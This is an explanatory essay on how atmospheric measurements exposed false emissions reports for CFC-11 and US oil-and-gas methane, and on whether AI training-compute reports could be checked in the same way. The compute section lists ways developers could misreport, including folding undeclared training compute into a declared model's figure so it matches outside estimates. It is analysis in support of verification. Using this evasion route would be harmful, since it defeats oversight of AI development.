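# When outside observation can expose a false emissions report, and whether compute reports could be checked the same way

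## Self-reports, outside observation and what it means to expose a false report

Much of what governments know about pollution comes from the polluters. A country adds up how much of a chemical its factories made, or how much gas escaped from its wells, and sends the total to an international body. A company does the same for its national regulator. A figure that a country or company gives about its own activity is a self-report, and whoever receives it usually has no second figure to compare it with. Some gases are an exception because the wind carries them to places where other people can measure them. In two well-known cases, such measurements contradicted the official figures. One involved CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that all countries had agreed to stop making, and the other involved methane from oil and gas fields. Some governments now also ask AI developers to report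 how much computation they used to train a model, which raises the question of whether outsiders could check that figure in the same way.

### Where the official number comes from

Countries that report greenhouse gases follow guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on climate. In its short guide to them, the IPCC (2008) reduces the commonest method to one multiplication:

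emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure how much of something people did, such as the tonnes of fuel they burned. The emission factor is the assumed emission per unit of that activity, in this case the mass of carbon dioxide per tonne of fuel. A country multiplies the two for every category, from cars to landfills, and adds up the results. This produces a bottom-up inventory, an estimate built from counts of activities or equipment and assumed rates for each. Nobody measures the total. This hardly matters for fuel, since the carbon in a tonne of fuel varies little. It matters a good deal for leaking valves, because the factor comes from tests on a sample of valves, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well that sample represents the valves in use.

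The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, asks for something simpler. Its 198 parties report tonnes made rather than tonnes emitted, so no emission factor comes into it. Each party has nine months after the end of a year to declare, substance by substance, what it produced, imported, exported, destroyed and used as feedstock (raw material that a factory turns into another chemical). Officials at the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, then do the subtraction. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), the basic formula is

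production = amount produced − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

and the parties judge a state's compliance by comparing the result with its limit. In its instructions for the forms, the Ozone Secretariat tells states plainly that the control measures rest on levels calculated from the data they send in.

States sometimes get these forms wrong. Of the eight possible breaches for 2024 still on the Ozone Secretariat's list in August 2026, five disappeared when the states concerned corrected their data. Eritrea first reported consuming HFCs, the refrigerant gases that replaced CFCs, equivalent to 169,266 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its limit was 169,249, and its corrected figure was 169,245. Uganda's figure fell from 94,318 to 35,728, against a limit of 39,432. These may well be ordinary clerical corrections, but someone who has only the forms cannot tell whether a state was fixing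 a mistake or changing its figure to get under the limit.

### Starting from the air

Top-down observation estimates an activity from its effects in the outside world, without using the reporter's records. *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) applies the term to studies that measure raised methane levels from aircraft, satellites or towers and infer the combined emissions of every source across a large area. The IPCC (2019) values atmospheric measurements for this purpose because they are largely independent of the activity data and emission factors used to compile an inventory.

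The IPCC also uses "top-down" for a quick check on national statistics, in which a compiler applies standard factors to a figure such as the country's total fuel supply. This check is good at catching calculation errors, but it relies on the country's own records and will reproduce any falsehood in them. It is therefore not the kind of top-down observation needed to catch a false report. The IPCC tells compilers to make sure that an independent estimate does not share its underlying data with the inventory, because otherwise the comparison is meaningless.

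A bottom-up estimate does not have to be self-reported. Alvarez and colleagues built their own mainly from measurements taken downwind of individual facilities, with little or no warning to the operators, and then compared it with the government's inventory.

Few countries check their reported emissions against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2019 the IPCC did not count this comparison among its standard tools, citing the cost, the specialist skill required and the scarcity of measuring stations. Britain and Switzerland, however, already used it every year to verify their inventories for the main greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

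### Four ways for a report to be false

A top-down estimate and a self-report have a discrepancy when they differ by more than the uncertainty of both. Sometimes the reporter lied, meaning that it had the true figure, or a better one, and sent in another. A discrepancy can also arise in at least three other ways.

A figure can be right for everything it covers and still omit something that belongs in it. For years, the American methane inventory included very little methane from gathering operations, the equipment that moves raw gas from wells to processing plants, until researchers measured them. On the Montreal Protocol's forms, an empty cell could mean zero or that nobody looked, so the parties have asked states to write a number in every cell, including zeros. Eight states left blanks in their forms for 2024, and the Ozone Secretariat had to write to ask them what the blanks meant.

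A reporter can also apply a bad method honestly. The IPCC recounts that British researchers compared their national inventory for HFC-134a, a refrigerant in car air conditioners, with an estimate from atmospheric measurements, and the inventory appeared to be too high. The inventory team reviewed its assumptions about car air conditioning, found several that were shaky, and revised them, after which the two estimates agreed better. The original inventory had overstated Britain's emissions, whereas a dishonest reporter would usually understate them.

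Finally, a government can report a false total without knowing it. It adds up its firms' declarations in good faith, but some firms make or emit something they never declare. This can only happen when the party that reports is not the one that makes or emits the substance, which is nearly always the case when a state reports.

An invented case shows how little the discrepancy helps to distinguish between these possibilities. A country called Norland reports that its 1,000 industrial chillers each leak 10 kilograms of a man-made gas a year, or 10 tonnes in total. Measurements from stations downwind give an estimate of 30 tonnes, give or take 5. Each row of the table describes a situation that would produce exactly these figures.

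| Kind of false report | Chillers in use | Yearly leak from each | What went on in the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 3,000 | 10 kg | Officials counted 3,000 and wrote 1,000 |
| Omission | 3,000 | 10 kg | Officials surveyed factories and left out 2,000 chillers in supermarkets |
| Bad method | 1,000 | 30 kg | Officials took the leak rate from tests on new chillers, and old ones leak more |
| Ignorance | 3,000 | 10 kg | Firms ran 2,000 unlicensed chillers and hid them from officials |

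In every row, Norland emits 30 tonnes of gas and the stations record the same thing. If it had promised to stay under 15 tonnes, it has broken that promise in every row. Observation can therefore show that the report is false, and roughly by how much, but not whether Norland intended to deceive. More stations would help a little. If they traced plumes to supermarkets, for instance, the bad method would be a less likely explanation. But no instrument downwind can distinguish the lie from the ignorance, because the two cases differ only in what officials knew. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the ministry's worksheets or an employee who talks.

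The rows also overlap. A ministry that starts with a bad method moves closer to lying if it keeps using an old leak rate for years after its own engineers have complained about it. A government that would rather not inspect its firms doesn't know what they emit, partly by choice.

### What "exposing" a report involves

When people say that outsiders exposed a false report, they may therefore mean any of four steps, and an investigation may succeed at some of these and fail at others.

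1. Noticing a discrepancy. Somebody compares a reported figure with an observation and finds a gap that the uncertainties do not cover.
2. Ruling out innocent explanations. Norland's extra gas might be leaking from scrapped chillers that nobody was obliged to report, or the observers may have got the wind wrong.
3. Attributing the discrepancy. The investigators assign the gas to a region, a facility or a responsible party, and make sure that it does not come from the country next door.
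4. Confirming it on the ground. Inspectors, journalists or the police find the chillers, or the factory, or the second set of books.

Enthusiasts for outside observation are most likely to rush the second step, which is accounting for uncertainty in the outside estimate. The IPCC warns that a mismatch with an alternative calculation does not by itself prove the inventory wrong, since the alternative may have large uncertainties of its own. The gap becomes evidence of a false report only after these have been dealt with, and evidence against anyone in particular only after attribution. Only confirmation on the ground can address intent, and even then an inspector who finds 2,000 hidden chillers has learned that the firms concealed them, but not whether an official knowingly ignored them.

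### Two gases

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, was used as an aerosol propellant, a solvent and a refrigerant, but the use that matters most for its later history is foam blowing, in which manufacturers used the gas to form the small cells that make plastic foam a good insulator. Most of the gas stays in the foam and leaks out over decades. The Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11* puts total production before 2010 at about 10 million tonnes, of which about 1.5 million remain in foam, chillers and landfills. The gas that has been produced but not yet released is called the bank. Developed countries had to end CFC production by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010, according to SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, a table from a documentation centre in southern Africa.

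The Montreal Protocol phased out CFC production, but it doesn't count CFCs used as feedstock to make other chemicals. In 2024 six parties reported making a total of 179,037 tonnes of CFCs, and all but 49 tonnes went to feedstock use in the countries that made them. A state can therefore produce a large amount of a phased-out gas while its production under the treaty is zero. When CFCs are detected in the air, a state can offer feedstock production as an innocent explanation, or the bank of CFCs still held in old equipment and foam.

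After scientists reported in 2018 that CFC-11 emissions were rising, the case went through all four steps, though not in order. The emissions were traced to eastern China in 2019. By then, as an MIT announcement acknowledges, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. The EIA, a campaign group, argues in *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* that illegal production and use in China was the cause. None of this establishes what the Chinese government knew. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) quotes an embassy spokesperson who promised that China would "continue cracking down on illegal production and use". This implies that firms had deceived the government, an account that the air samples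 can neither support nor undermine. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the treaty's scientific panel, refers to "unreported production". The phrase is apt because it all but rules out an honest use of a bad method and leaves the other three possibilities open.

Methane is a different case because no treaty obliges a country to report zero emissions. It is a potent greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas, and it escapes all along the supply chain, from wells and storage tanks to compressors and pipelines. Governments publish inventories under the UN climate convention, and they have traditionally estimated oil and gas emissions by counting components and applying an emission factor to each. Alvarez and colleagues argued in 2018 that this method misses large releases because the factors are derived from equipment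 in normal working order. At any given moment, they argued, a small share of sites releases a large share of the gas, usually because something has broken. If they are right, an inventory can fall far short of what aircraft measure over the same fields even if nobody has been dishonest.

### The figure for AI models

Developers train an AI model by having computers repeatedly run data through it and, after each pass, adjust the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second.

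A developer can work out the total much as a ministry works out its emissions. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days, which is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, the run comes to

10^4 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

In a compute report, chip-time corresponds to the activity data and the assumed speed to the emission factor. Compute reports can also be wrong in the same ways as emissions reports. The developer may write down a number smaller than the true one. It may count the final run but omit earlier stages that went into the same model. It may use the manufacturer's advertised speed when the chips ran at half that speed, and so report double the actual compute. A government that reports on behalf of its laboratories may know only what they have told it.

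Motives for misreporting are less one-sided for compute than for pollution. A developer has reason to under-report where a law attaches duties to models above a certain amount of training compute, where an agreement caps that amount, or where it wants rivals to underestimate its spending. It has reason to over-report when it wants investors, customers or recruits to think it is ahead. Environmental treaties can also give states a reason to over-report. A state's HFC limit depends on what it reported for certain baseline years, so a higher baseline gives it a higher limit later. Mali has asked to raise its 2020 figure from 81,130 to 1,414,693 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, though the old figure may simply have been a bad undercount. The request was still pending when the Ozone Secretariat published its list.

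A further reason applies to compute and has no close parallel in Norland. Suppose outsiders can estimate how much computation a data centre performed in a year, and the developer used part of it to train a model it does not want to declare. The developer can add that part to the figure it reports for a model it does declare. The reported total would then match the outsiders' estimate.

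## A physical trace that the reporter cannot suppress

A ministry that changes a number in its emissions report still cannot recover the gas that has escaped from a factory. Most activities leave a physical trace, but few traces are useful for checking a report. A trace needs four properties to serve as a signature, which is a physical effect that an outsider can measure and distinguish from the effects of other causes.

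1. It necessarily accompanies the activity. If the reporter can carry on without producing the trace, or can capture it cheaply, observers will catch only the careless.
2. It reaches places that the reporter does not control. Waste in a locked shed may be excellent evidence, but nobody outside can sample it.
3. It lasts long enough for somebody to measure it. The noise of a machine ends when the machine stops.
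4. It has few other causes. Nearly every factory emits carbon dioxide, so carbon dioxide downwind is poor evidence of what a particular factory makes.

These are matters of degree, and CFC-11 and methane do well on different ones.

| Property | CFC-11 | Methane from oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanies the activity | Closely for foam blowing, loosely for feedstock use | Completely, since the leak is what the country reports |
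| Reaches places outside the reporter's control | Yes, in both hemispheres | Yes, but it is easiest to recognise near the source |
| Lasts | About 50 years | About a decade as a gas, a few hours as a plume |
| Has few other causes | No natural sources, though old foam and equipment leak it | Many, including wetlands, cattle, rice fields and landfills |

Measured emissions are a more direct check on methane reports than on CFC-11 reports, because countries report methane as tonnes emitted and CFC-11 as tonnes produced. An operator can get rid of a methane plume only by stopping the leak, which also ends the emissions. For CFC-11, observers have to infer production from measured emissions. A factory that makes the gas only as feedstock may release very little, so air samples are weak evidence about that factory. But a firm that blows foam with CFC-11 cannot stop the gas from leaking out of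 panels already installed in other people's walls.

Observers over an oil field detect a methane leak by looking for a plume, a patch of air with measurably more methane than the air around it. Wind dilutes the plume within hours. The methane stays in the atmosphere for about a decade, but it mixes with methane from cattle and wetlands, and measurements of the global average can't be used to identify which part came from a broken valve. Observers therefore have to be near the field during the leak, and they will miss one that starts after their aircraft leaves and stops before it returns.

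*Quantifying the Imprints of Stratospheric Contributions to Interhemispheric Differences in Tropospheric CFC-11* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2021) notes that CFC-11 has no natural sources. The gas also survives long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere, so a few stations thousands of kilometres from any factory can detect a change in global emissions, even if they can't tell which country is responsible.

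### The decline that slowed

In 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported such a change in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They used air from 12 remote sites between northern Canada and the South Pole, all in the monitoring programme of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). About once a week, staff at the sites fill a pair of flasks when the wind blows from a clean direction. They send the flasks to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, which analyses the air on two kinds of instrument. Six of the sites also have automatic instruments that measure the air several times a day.

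From 2002 to 2012, the global mole fraction of CFC-11 fell at a constant rate of 2.1 ± 0.3 ppt a year. This was already slightly odd, because scientists had projected that the decline would speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 as reported production fell toward zero and the amount of gas left in old foam shrank. After 2012 the decline slowed, and between mid-2015 and mid-2017 the mole fraction fell by only 1.0 ± 0.2 ppt a year.

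A faulty instrument could produce a slowdown like this, but all three measurement systems recorded it. Dwayne Heard, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Leeds commenting in Chemistry World's *Surprise increase in trichlorofluoromethane emissions linked to east Asia*, thought this safely ruled out experimental error. That may be a little strong, because the three systems share reference gases that NOAA prepares itself. Still, a fault in those gases would not easily explain two other changes that appeared at about the same time.

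One sign of the rising emissions was the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres. Most CFC-11 emissions occur in the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so northern air contains slightly more of the gas than southern air. The difference grows as global emissions rise, and annual figures for the two were closely correlated from 1978 to 2016. The difference had shrunk as CFC-11 went out of use, but after 2012 it grew by 50%, to a size last recorded in the late 1990s. An instrument that slowly began to read too high would raise the northern and southern figures alike and leave the difference nearly unchanged.

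The other change appeared at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where some of the air that arrives in autumn has passed over the industrial regions of eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues compared CFC-11 with two gases that these regions emit in large quantities, the refrigerant HCFC-22 and the solvent dichloromethane. Every autumn from 2009 onwards, the two gases rose and fell together from one flask of air to the next, but CFC-11 began to peak in the same flasks only after 2012. This suggested that the extra CFC-11 came from eastern Asia, although measurements taken so far away could not establish its source. It also made it much harder to argue that CFC-11 emissions had not risen.

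The team estimated emissions from the measurements with a simple model that divides the atmosphere into three boxes: the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere, and the stratosphere, the layer above about 10 to 15 kilometres where sunlight destroys CFC-11. The model gave average emissions of 54 ± 3 gigagrams (Gg; 1 Gg is 1,000 tonnes) a year for 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 Gg a year for 2014–2016. Average annual emissions thus rose by 13 ± 5 Gg, or about 25%. Emissions had last been that high in 2001, when countries reported making 32 Gg of CFC-11, compared with the 0.1 Gg they reported for 2014.

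Chemistry World misread the increase as around 25% each year since 2012. Growth at that rate would have taken emissions from 54 Gg to more than 130 Gg by 2016. In the model's annual figures, emissions rose from 51 Gg in 2012 to 59 in 2013 and 69 in 2014, then roughly levelled off, at 65 in 2015 and 68 in 2016.

### From a mole fraction to an emission

A reader can get most of the way to these numbers with one equation. Suppose that the atmosphere is a single, well-mixed box. The mass of CFC-11 in it, called the burden, grows when somebody emits the gas and shrinks when sunlight destroys it:

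change in burden = emissions − loss

The lifetime of a gas is its burden divided by the amount destroyed each year. If the lifetime is 50 years, one-fiftieth of the burden disappears annually. Replacing the loss with burden ÷ lifetime and rearranging gives

emissions = change in burden + burden ÷ lifetime

Stations measure mole fractions, so the calculation also needs the mass of CFC-11 that corresponds to 1 ppt. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10^20 moles of air. One part in 10^12 of that is 1.77 × 10^8 moles, and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137.4 grams, so 1 ppt is about 2.43 × 10^10 grams, or 24.3 Gg.

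In the middle of the 2002–2012 period, the mole fraction was around 245 ppt and falling by 2.1 a year. With the lifetime of 57.5 years that Montzka and colleagues used for their main estimates, emissions come to

(−2.1 × 24.3) + (245 × 24.3 ÷ 57.5) = −51.0 + 103.5 = 52.5 Gg a year.

A few years later the mole fraction was around 230 ppt and falling by 1.0 a year, which gives

(−1.0 × 24.3) + (230 × 24.3 ÷ 57.5) = −24.3 + 97.2 = 72.9 Gg a year.

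Under this equation, the amount in the air can fall even while emissions are substantial or rising. In the earlier period, sunlight destroyed about 104 Gg a year and people released about half as much. If emissions had stopped, the amount in the air would have fallen by about 104 Gg a year.

The weak point is the lifetime, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers estimate it from models of atmospheric chemistry, from satellite data, or by finding the lifetime that reconciles observed mole fractions with assumed past emissions. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) lists the results. International assessments in the early 2000s used 45 years. A later review recommended 52, with a likely range of 43 to 67, and the 2021 paper's own method gave 49 for 2010. The next table repeats the one-box calculation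 for the recommended value, both ends of its range and the 57.5 years used above.

| Assumed lifetime (years) | Emissions at 245 ppt, falling by 2.1 a year (Gg a year) | Emissions at 230 ppt, falling by 1.0 a year (Gg a year) | Rise (Gg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 87.4 | 105.7 | 18.3 |
| 52 | 63.5 | 83.2 | 19.7 |
| 57.5 | 52.5 | 72.9 | 20.4 |
| 67 | 37.8 | 59.1 | 21.3 |

Across this range, the estimate for the earlier period more than doubles, from 38 to 87 Gg, while the rise changes by only 3. Subtracting one period from the other shows why:

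rise = 24.3 × (2.1 − 1.0) − 24.3 × (245 − 230) ÷ lifetime ≈ 26.7 − 365 ÷ lifetime

The lifetime now divides only the 15 ppt by which the burden shrank between the periods, instead of the whole burden. An observer can therefore be fairly sure that global CFC-11 emissions rose, even without knowing their total. Montzka and colleagues found the same in their fuller model, where varying the lifetime from 43 to 67 years contributes just 1.5 Gg to the uncertainty of ±5 Gg. The percentage rise is more sensitive to the lifetime because it depends on the starting level. With a lifetime of 52 years, their 25% rise becomes 21%.

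The one-box rise of about 20 Gg is well above the published 13 Gg, partly because the two cover different years. The one-box estimate uses the decline of 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017, whereas the published figure averages emissions over 2014–2016. The result is also sensitive to the rate of decline. If the mole fraction had fallen by 1.25 ppt a year, the later estimate would drop from 73 Gg to 67 Gg, the same as in the three-box model.

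A one-box calculation also overestimates the new emissions because it applies the surface rate of decline to all of the air. Air takes several years to travel up to the region where sunlight destroys CFC-11 and back down, so the stratosphere lags behind the surface. When the decline at the surface slows, the stratosphere keeps losing CFC-11 at nearly the old rate for a while, and the total burden shrinks faster than the surface rate indicates. Giving the stratosphere its own box reduces this error.

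### The circulation objection

Both models assume that the atmosphere removes CFC-11 at a steady rate, but that rate may have changed. Air depleted of the gas sinks from the stratosphere and dilutes the CFC-11 near the ground. If less of this air comes down for a few years, or if less CFC-11 reaches the region where it is destroyed, the decline at the surface will slow even if emissions do not rise. With emissions held at 52.5 Gg, the one-box equation would account for the whole slowdown only if the lifetime of CFC-11 lengthened from 57.5 years to about 73.

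This is a serious possibility because the stratosphere does vary over periods of a few years. In the tropics, high-altitude winds reverse direction in a cycle of a little over two years. According to NOAA, a study in *Nature Geoscience* found that this cycle is the main cause of variation in trace gases at the surface over periods of one to five years. The slowdown Montzka's team found was only about four years old. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs winds across the globe, also occurred in late 2015 and early 2016.

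Montzka and colleagues raised the objection themselves and tested it with two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, using reconstructions of each year's winds. They first ran the models with their own estimate of emissions, including the rise. The simulated CFC-11 matched the observations until 2012 but then declined too slowly. Most of the mismatch disappeared when they repeated the 2012 winds in every later year, so the actual winds had slowed the decline somewhat. They then kept the actual winds but held emissions constant after 2012. The simulated CFC-11 now declined too quickly, so the winds could not account for the whole slowdown. The observations lay between the two sets of simulations that used the actual winds, and the team concluded that changes in circulation might account for up to half of the 13 Gg.

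Their main evidence against attributing all of it to circulation was the difference between the hemispheres. This difference did not grow in any simulation that held emissions constant after 2012, and grew only when emissions increased. The size of the growth was weaker evidence, because it was larger than the measured value in some simulations and smaller in others, depending on details such as where the modellers had placed the emissions.

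Slower mixing across the equator could also widen the difference between north and south. To produce the observed change, the time the hemispheres take to exchange air would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years. That would have affected other gases too, so the team checked HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, another refrigerant, and found that the exchange time had changed by less than 10%. The team used other long-lived gases to check for changes in the stratosphere. The growth rates of several of them peaked in 2015, as one would expect from a common disturbance, but only CFC-11 showed a change so large and sustained.

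A later test weakened the reply slightly. Lickley and colleagues asked how much a disturbance in the stratosphere can alter the difference between the hemispheres at the surface. They used ten simulations of the atmosphere to learn how changes in the northern stratosphere affect the air below some months later. They then applied that relationship to satellite measurements of the stratosphere and compared the prediction with data from a second network of ground stations. Between 2012 and 2015, the north–south difference in CFC-11, taken over latitudes beyond 50°, grew by 1.7 ppt. The stratosphere accounted for 0.5 ± 0.1 ppt of that, so a little under a third of the growth came from circulation rather than new emissions.

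The remaining growth is still hard to explain without higher emissions. In the simulations, stratospheric effects lasted about a year from peak to trough, but the observed excess lasted several years. For nitrous oxide, which sunlight also destroys in the stratosphere, the method explained about 60% of the variation in the north–south growth rate, much as it had in the simulations. For CFC-11 it explained only about 30%, as one would expect if something besides the stratosphere was affecting that gas in particular.

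Emissions therefore fairly certainly rose, although changes in circulation make the size of the rise uncertain. Even if changing winds caused as much as half of the apparent rise, emissions still went up by 6 or 7 Gg a year. The Mauna Loa flasks also suggest a real rise, because CFC-11 peaked in the same samples as a refrigerant and a solvent from Asian industry, and there is no obvious way for a disturbance in the stratosphere to cause that. This evidence doesn't rule out old foam leaking faster, which would also increase emissions.

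### The cost of persistence

CFC-11 lasts long enough in the atmosphere for distant stations to notice the rise, but its long life also made the rise hard to see because so much older gas was still in the air. At 230 ppt, the atmosphere held about 5,600 Gg of CFC-11, nearly all of it released over previous decades, when making it was legal. An extra 13 Gg adds about 0.2%, or roughly half a part per trillion.

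Suppose instead that CFC-11 lasted only one year. Emissions of 54 Gg a year would then sustain a burden of just 54 Gg, and another 13 Gg a year would raise it by nearly a quarter within about three years. An observer could detect that increase without a particularly good instrument, but would need stations closer to the source because much of the gas would disappear before it had mixed across the equator. Methane plumes are an extreme case of this tradeoff. They stand out clearly from the surrounding air, but only nearby and only for hours.

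Detecting the rise in CFC-11 emissions required very precise instruments. Montzka and colleagues report that two flasks filled together typically agree to within 0.25 ppt (0.1%), compared with 0.4 ppt before a detector upgrade in 2009. Averaging over many flasks and sites reduced the uncertainty of the global annual mean to between 0.1 and 0.2 ppt. That gives an uncertainty of 1.5 to 3 Gg in a single year's emissions, small enough for a rise of 13 Gg to be detectable. With twice the measurement error, the case would have been much weaker, especially if circulation caused part of the rise.

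Even with perfect instruments, observers could not have drawn a conclusion immediately. During the steady decade before 2012, the annual decline varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3 ppt. A change of 0.5 ppt is less than twice that, so one year of slower decline could easily have been chance. If the years were independent, averaging three would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.17 ppt, and the same change would be about three times that. But the years are not quite independent, because a disturbance in the stratosphere can carry over from one to the next. An observer therefore has to wait somewhat longer than this calculation suggests, or find supporting evidence such as the difference between the hemispheres.

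Less than 2% of the extra CFC-11 disappears each year, so evidence of an unreported source accumulates. A source of constant size adds about half a part per trillion (ppt) annually, and after four years the air contains about 2 ppt more than it otherwise would. Stopping the emissions does not remove the gas already released, and about 70% of what escaped in any one year will still be in the air 20 years later. By then, though, it will be indistinguishable from CFC-11 released in the 1970s, and only a continuous series of earlier measurements can show when it arrived.

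The wait also gives an offender time to keep emitting. The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 began to slow after 2012, and Montzka's team submitted its paper in November 2017. At 13,000 tonnes a year from 2014 onwards, roughly 50,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 had escaped by then.

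## A claim definite enough to be contradicted

A measurement can contradict a report only if some measurements would be impossible, or at least very surprising, if the report were true. The extra CFC-11 in the air contradicted governments' reports because the figures they had submitted for CFC-11 came to almost nothing by 2014. It would not have contradicted them if they had only promised to make less. A government that says "we are bringing our emissions down" could keep saying so through almost any series of readings.

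HFC-23 is a strong greenhouse gas and an accidental by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment, an addition to the Montreal Protocol that covers HFCs, has obliged its parties to destroy the by-product "to the extent practicable". The parties must also report how many tonnes they emitted. Air samples can show that a reported tonnage is wrong, but they can't show that a country failed to destroy as much as was practicable.

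### From a gap to a false report

The argument that takes an investigator from a discrepancy to a false report has four premises.

1. If the report is true and nothing unusual is going on, a quantity that outsiders can measure has the value R.
2. Measurements put that quantity at O.
3. The errors in R and O are too small to close the gap between them.
4. Nothing unusual is going on that would explain the gap innocently.
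5. Therefore the report is false.

The first premise looks trivial when a country reports tonnes emitted and outsiders estimate the same quantity. It is harder to establish when the country reports production instead, or when the report covers a different area or year from the measurements.

For the third premise there is a standard test. If e_R and e_O are the error ranges of the two figures, at the same level of confidence and independent of each other, the gap is a discrepancy when

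|O − R| > √(e_R² + e_O²).

Norland, the invented country with the leaking chillers, reported 10 tonnes with no error range, while station measurements gave 30 ± 5. The gap of 20 is four times the measurement error. If the ministry had said true emissions might be 20 tonnes higher than its figure, the right-hand side would be √(20² + 5²) ≈ 20.6, and the same measurements would no longer contradict the report. A reporter can therefore protect a figure by giving it a wide error range, but a flat zero has no such protection.

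Investigators have no formula for establishing the fourth premise. They have to think of the innocent explanations themselves and test each one, and they can never be certain they have thought of them all.

### CFC-11 and the bank

If a country truthfully reports zero production of CFC-11, its emissions come only from the "bank", the CFC-11 still held in old foam and chillers, and they decline as the bank empties. Global emissions rose after 2012, which conflicts with this decline unless something made the bank leak faster.

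Global measurements alone could not easily rule out the bank as the source of the extra emissions. The bank is about 1,500 Gg, so emissions of 54 Gg a year mean that roughly 3.6% of it escapes each year. To supply 67 Gg, that rate would have to be about 4.5%. Nobody knows the leakage rate from the world's fridges, roofs and landfills to within one percentage point. The measurements showed that more CFC-11 was escaping, but they were compatible with every country having reported its production truthfully.

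Regional measurements made the bank explanation much harder to defend. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses data from downwind stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China emitted 56 ± 7 Gg from 2014 to 2017, while the estimated bank for all of China in 2013 was 54 Gg. If the bank had been the only source, essentially every insulated panel and old refrigerator in the country would have to have lost all of its CFC-11 within those four years. Emissions would also have fallen as the supply ran out.

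A wave of demolition could raise emissions for a while, because crushing foam releases in an afternoon gas that might otherwise take decades to leak. But that gas would still come out of the same 54 Gg.

The bank estimate is open to more doubt. Nobody has directly measured the CFC-11 in China's walls. Analysts calculate a bank by adding up past production and subtracting what they think has already escaped, so they rely partly on the kind of report under suspicion. Earlier emissions also suggest that this estimate was low or that the Chinese bank was unusually leaky. Rigby and colleagues found that emissions in 2014–2017 were about 7 Gg a year higher than in 2008–2012, which puts the earlier level at around 7 Gg a year as well. At the global rate of 3.6%, a bank of 54 Gg would release only about 2 Gg a year. Some of the difference may have come from foam that firms had blown lawfully just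 before the ban.

For the report to be true, though, the bank would have to be much larger than estimated. Even a bank twice as large would have had to lose more than half its contents in four years, or about 17% a year. To supply 14 Gg a year at the global rate, the bank would have had to hold about 390 Gg, seven times the estimate. And if it were that large because factories had once made far more CFC-11 than China declared, the earlier reports would be false instead.

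A different sort of explanation is by-production, in which plants making some other chlorinated chemical also made new CFC-11 by accident. The treaty allows for some of this, since the parties agreed in 1992 not to count insignificant quantities produced inadvertently. But an additional 7,000 tonnes a year is hard to call insignificant, and the accidental production would have to have begun, or grown severalfold, after 2012. Even if this explanation were correct, the main difference would be that the false report left out by-production instead of hiding a factory.

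So the fourth premise is the weakest in the case of CFC-11, and its weakest part is the size of the bank. The premise still holds because the figures are so far apart.

### Methane and the American inventory

In its national inventory, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the oil and gas industry emitted 8.1 teragrams (Tg) of methane in 2015, with an error range of 6.7 to 10.2 Tg. A teragram is a million tonnes. Because the EPA had already reported emissions, merely finding methane would not contradict its estimate. Anyone who wants to do that has to measure the true amount quite well.

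Alvarez and colleagues used downwind measurements from 2012 to 2016 at facilities such as well sites and compressor stations. For each type of facility, they estimated the distribution of emissions, including the few very large ones, and scaled it up to the national number of facilities. This gave 13 Tg for 2015, which they put at 63% above the inventory. About four-fifths of the difference came from wells and the equipment beside them, for which they estimated 7.6 Tg and EPA estimated 3.5 Tg. For local gas distribution, they had too little new data, so they used EPA's number.

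Scaling up is risky if the sampled facilities are unusual, so the team compared its estimates with aircraft and other top-down estimates in nine producing areas that supply about a third of American gas. The two sets differed by 11% on average, with a 95% interval from −17% to 41%. The agreement is rather loose, but the methods have different weaknesses and both gave estimates well above the inventory.

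The third premise needs closer checking here than it did for CFC-11. Alvarez and colleagues argue that error cannot explain the gap because the 95% ranges do not overlap. Their range starts at about 12 Tg and EPA's ends at about 10, a difference of 20%. The entries in their table add up to 13.2 Tg with a lower error of 1.7, so with less rounding the ends are 11.5 and 10.2, about 13% apart. But the ranges don't have to be separate for the premise to hold. By the test above, the gap only has to exceed the combined error. The gap is 13.2 − 8.1 = 5.1 Tg, nearly twice the combined error of √(1.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 2.7 Tg.

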